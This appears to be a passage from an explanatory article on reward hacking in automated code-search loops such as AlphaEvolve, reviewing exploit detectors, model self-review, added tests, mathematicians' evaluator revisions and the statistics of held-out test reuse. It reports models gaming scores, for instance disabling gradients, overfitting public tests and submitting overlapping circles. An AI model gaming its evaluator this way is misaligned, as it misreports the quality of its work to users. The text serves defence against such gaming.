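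A simple arithmetic check could have removed the impossible scores on this task. The circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, can't exceed 1, so the sum of the radii for 26 circles is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers discarded scores above 3 when they compared the runs without a detector. An agent that reads the code is more useful for exploits with believable scores, such as slightly overlapping circles that score 2.64, but the study does not measure how many of those it catches.

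It also doesn't report how often the detector flagged honest programs. Other evidence suggests that detectors miss many exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of recorded exploits on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. Even a detector that misses 5% of exploits would have a 74% chance of missing at least one of 26 independent exploits, and one is enough to start a lineage. The search would then favour whatever the detector had missed. Barring detected exploits still helps, because it keeps them out of the archive and the prompts, but the final winner needs a separate check.

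AlphaEvolve can run such checks in stages, where a candidate moves to the next stage only if it did well in the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues describe this mainly as a way to save computing time. Staging also makes slow, accurate checks practical, since only promising candidates reach them.

### Asking the model to review its own search

Self-critique acts even later, on the next prompt. In their KernelBench and ALE-Bench study, Zhao and colleagues periodically showed the model its search history, including code changes and their scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included a warning. The scoring and selection rules stayed the same.

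The researchers tried reviews at random steps and a review after each improvement in the best public score. The table gives the share of results they labelled as reward hacking, averaged over three models:

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
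| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each improvement had the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. It is also hard to see why reviewing a random 15% of steps should help so much when 10% and 20% do not help at all. This suggests that the results vary a lot between runs for reasons other than the review schedule. A user who tried all four schedules and kept the best would be selecting partly for luck.

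Some KernelBench exploits, such as disabling gradients, are visible in the code. On ALE-Bench, the gaming label mostly means that a program fitted the public test cases too closely, which a model can't easily see by reading its own work. This might explain why review didn't help on ALE-Bench, but not why it did harm. On both benchmarks, the loop kept rewarding the public score, so even if a model heeded the warning, its new program could still lose to one of its earlier exploits.

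### More tests

Adding tests changes what the loop rewards. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features, first simpler ones and then some about as hard as the held-out tests.

For the SQL database, adding combined tests cut the gap between visible and held-out pass rates from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently build a database whose features worked together once this counted toward the score. For the C compiler, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. The researchers think the agents struggled to pass more tests with conflicting requirements for closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

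The gap is a poor measure of this remedy, though, because the new tests also change the visible pass rate. Suppose a program passes all the single-feature tests and 65% of the combined ones, so its gap is 35 points. If half of the visible tests are now combined tests, the same program passes 82.5% of the visible tests, and its gap falls to 17.5 points even though the program hasn't improved. The held-out pass rate would show more directly whether added tests are worth the time they take to write and run.

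### Mathematicians who revise the score

People can notice that a result is useless even when nobody has written a test for the flaw that makes it useless. The 11 mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study did this for three months while using AlphaEvolve on their own research problems.

Before launching an experiment, users could run the initial program and the evaluator in a short local test. A "critique agent" also checked for ways to game the score, using a list the AlphaEvolve team had built from experience. Bäuerle and colleagues say the agent was good at finding common problems, but exploits still often appeared during the search, and one mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

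To find exploits, the mathematicians looked at the constructions the programs produced, pictures of those constructions, and how the score had risen. They rarely found exploits by reading the code, since the programs could run to more than 1,000 lines. When they found an exploit, they changed the scoring or added a constraint, and started again. One participant's record shows a series of short runs on a single problem, then runs lasting several days once the setup seemed sound.

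Starting again has an advantage over repairing the evaluator mid-run, because the old archive may be full of exploits with high recorded scores that may keep appearing in the model's prompts. A user who wants to keep the legitimate programs would have to rescore the whole archive with the new evaluator.

This process takes expert time. With more than 200 experiments per person, some users had trouble remembering how one differed from the next. They had no strict limits on computing and could ask the AlphaEvolve team for advice, so other users may find it harder to keep restarting. The mathematicians published several papers from this work, which suggests that the process can produce real results. But the study had no comparison group and did not count how many exploits people caught or missed. Bäuerle and colleagues, who built the interface they were studying, say there is limited evidence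 that its tools are effective.

No detector could have replaced this work, because the evaluator was sometimes an accurate version of a request that turned out to be wrong.

### Why held-out tests wear out

Several of these remedies end with a held-out test. If the winner fails, the user will naturally find out why, repair the evaluator and run the search again. The repair may well improve the evaluator, but it depends on the held-out results, and so does the next winner. The same tests will therefore tend to overstate how good that winner is.

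This happens even if nobody copies a test into the evaluator. Suppose a user tries ten versions of the evaluator, and each leads to a program that would pass 70% of all the cases that matter. On a held-out suite of 100 random cases, each measured pass rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of ten independent results would be about 77% on average. A user who kept that version would report a gain of about seven points that was due only to chance.

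We can also put a limit on the damage. Suppose the suite contains *m* cases drawn at random, and the user has already made *k* yes-or-no decisions based on its results. These decisions can lead to at most 2ᵏ different final programs. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then guarantees with 95% probability that the measured pass rate is within

√((*k* ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*m*)

of the true one. With 100 cases, the margin is 14 points for a suite that nobody has used, 23 points after ten decisions and 44 points after fifty. These are worst cases, and ordinary use should do much less harm. But a full score reveals more than a yes or no, and a list of the failed tests reveals far more, so detailed feedback can use up a suite quickly.

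Zhong and colleagues' repair of the KernelBench evaluator carries this risk. They showed the fixer honest solutions that the evaluator had rejected. If those solutions came from the set used to measure the 98% acceptance rate, the rate will be somewhat lower for new solutions.

It is safest to divide the held-out tests into several sealed sets before the search begins and open a new one after each round of repairs, although smaller sets give noisier results. Once users have used a set to guide a repair, they can add its tests to the visible suite, where they still help the search. Users can also make a set last for more rounds by checking only whether the winner passes some threshold, but they then learn less about what to fix. A complete check stays reliable however many times it is repeated, because it compares all 4,096 coefficients.
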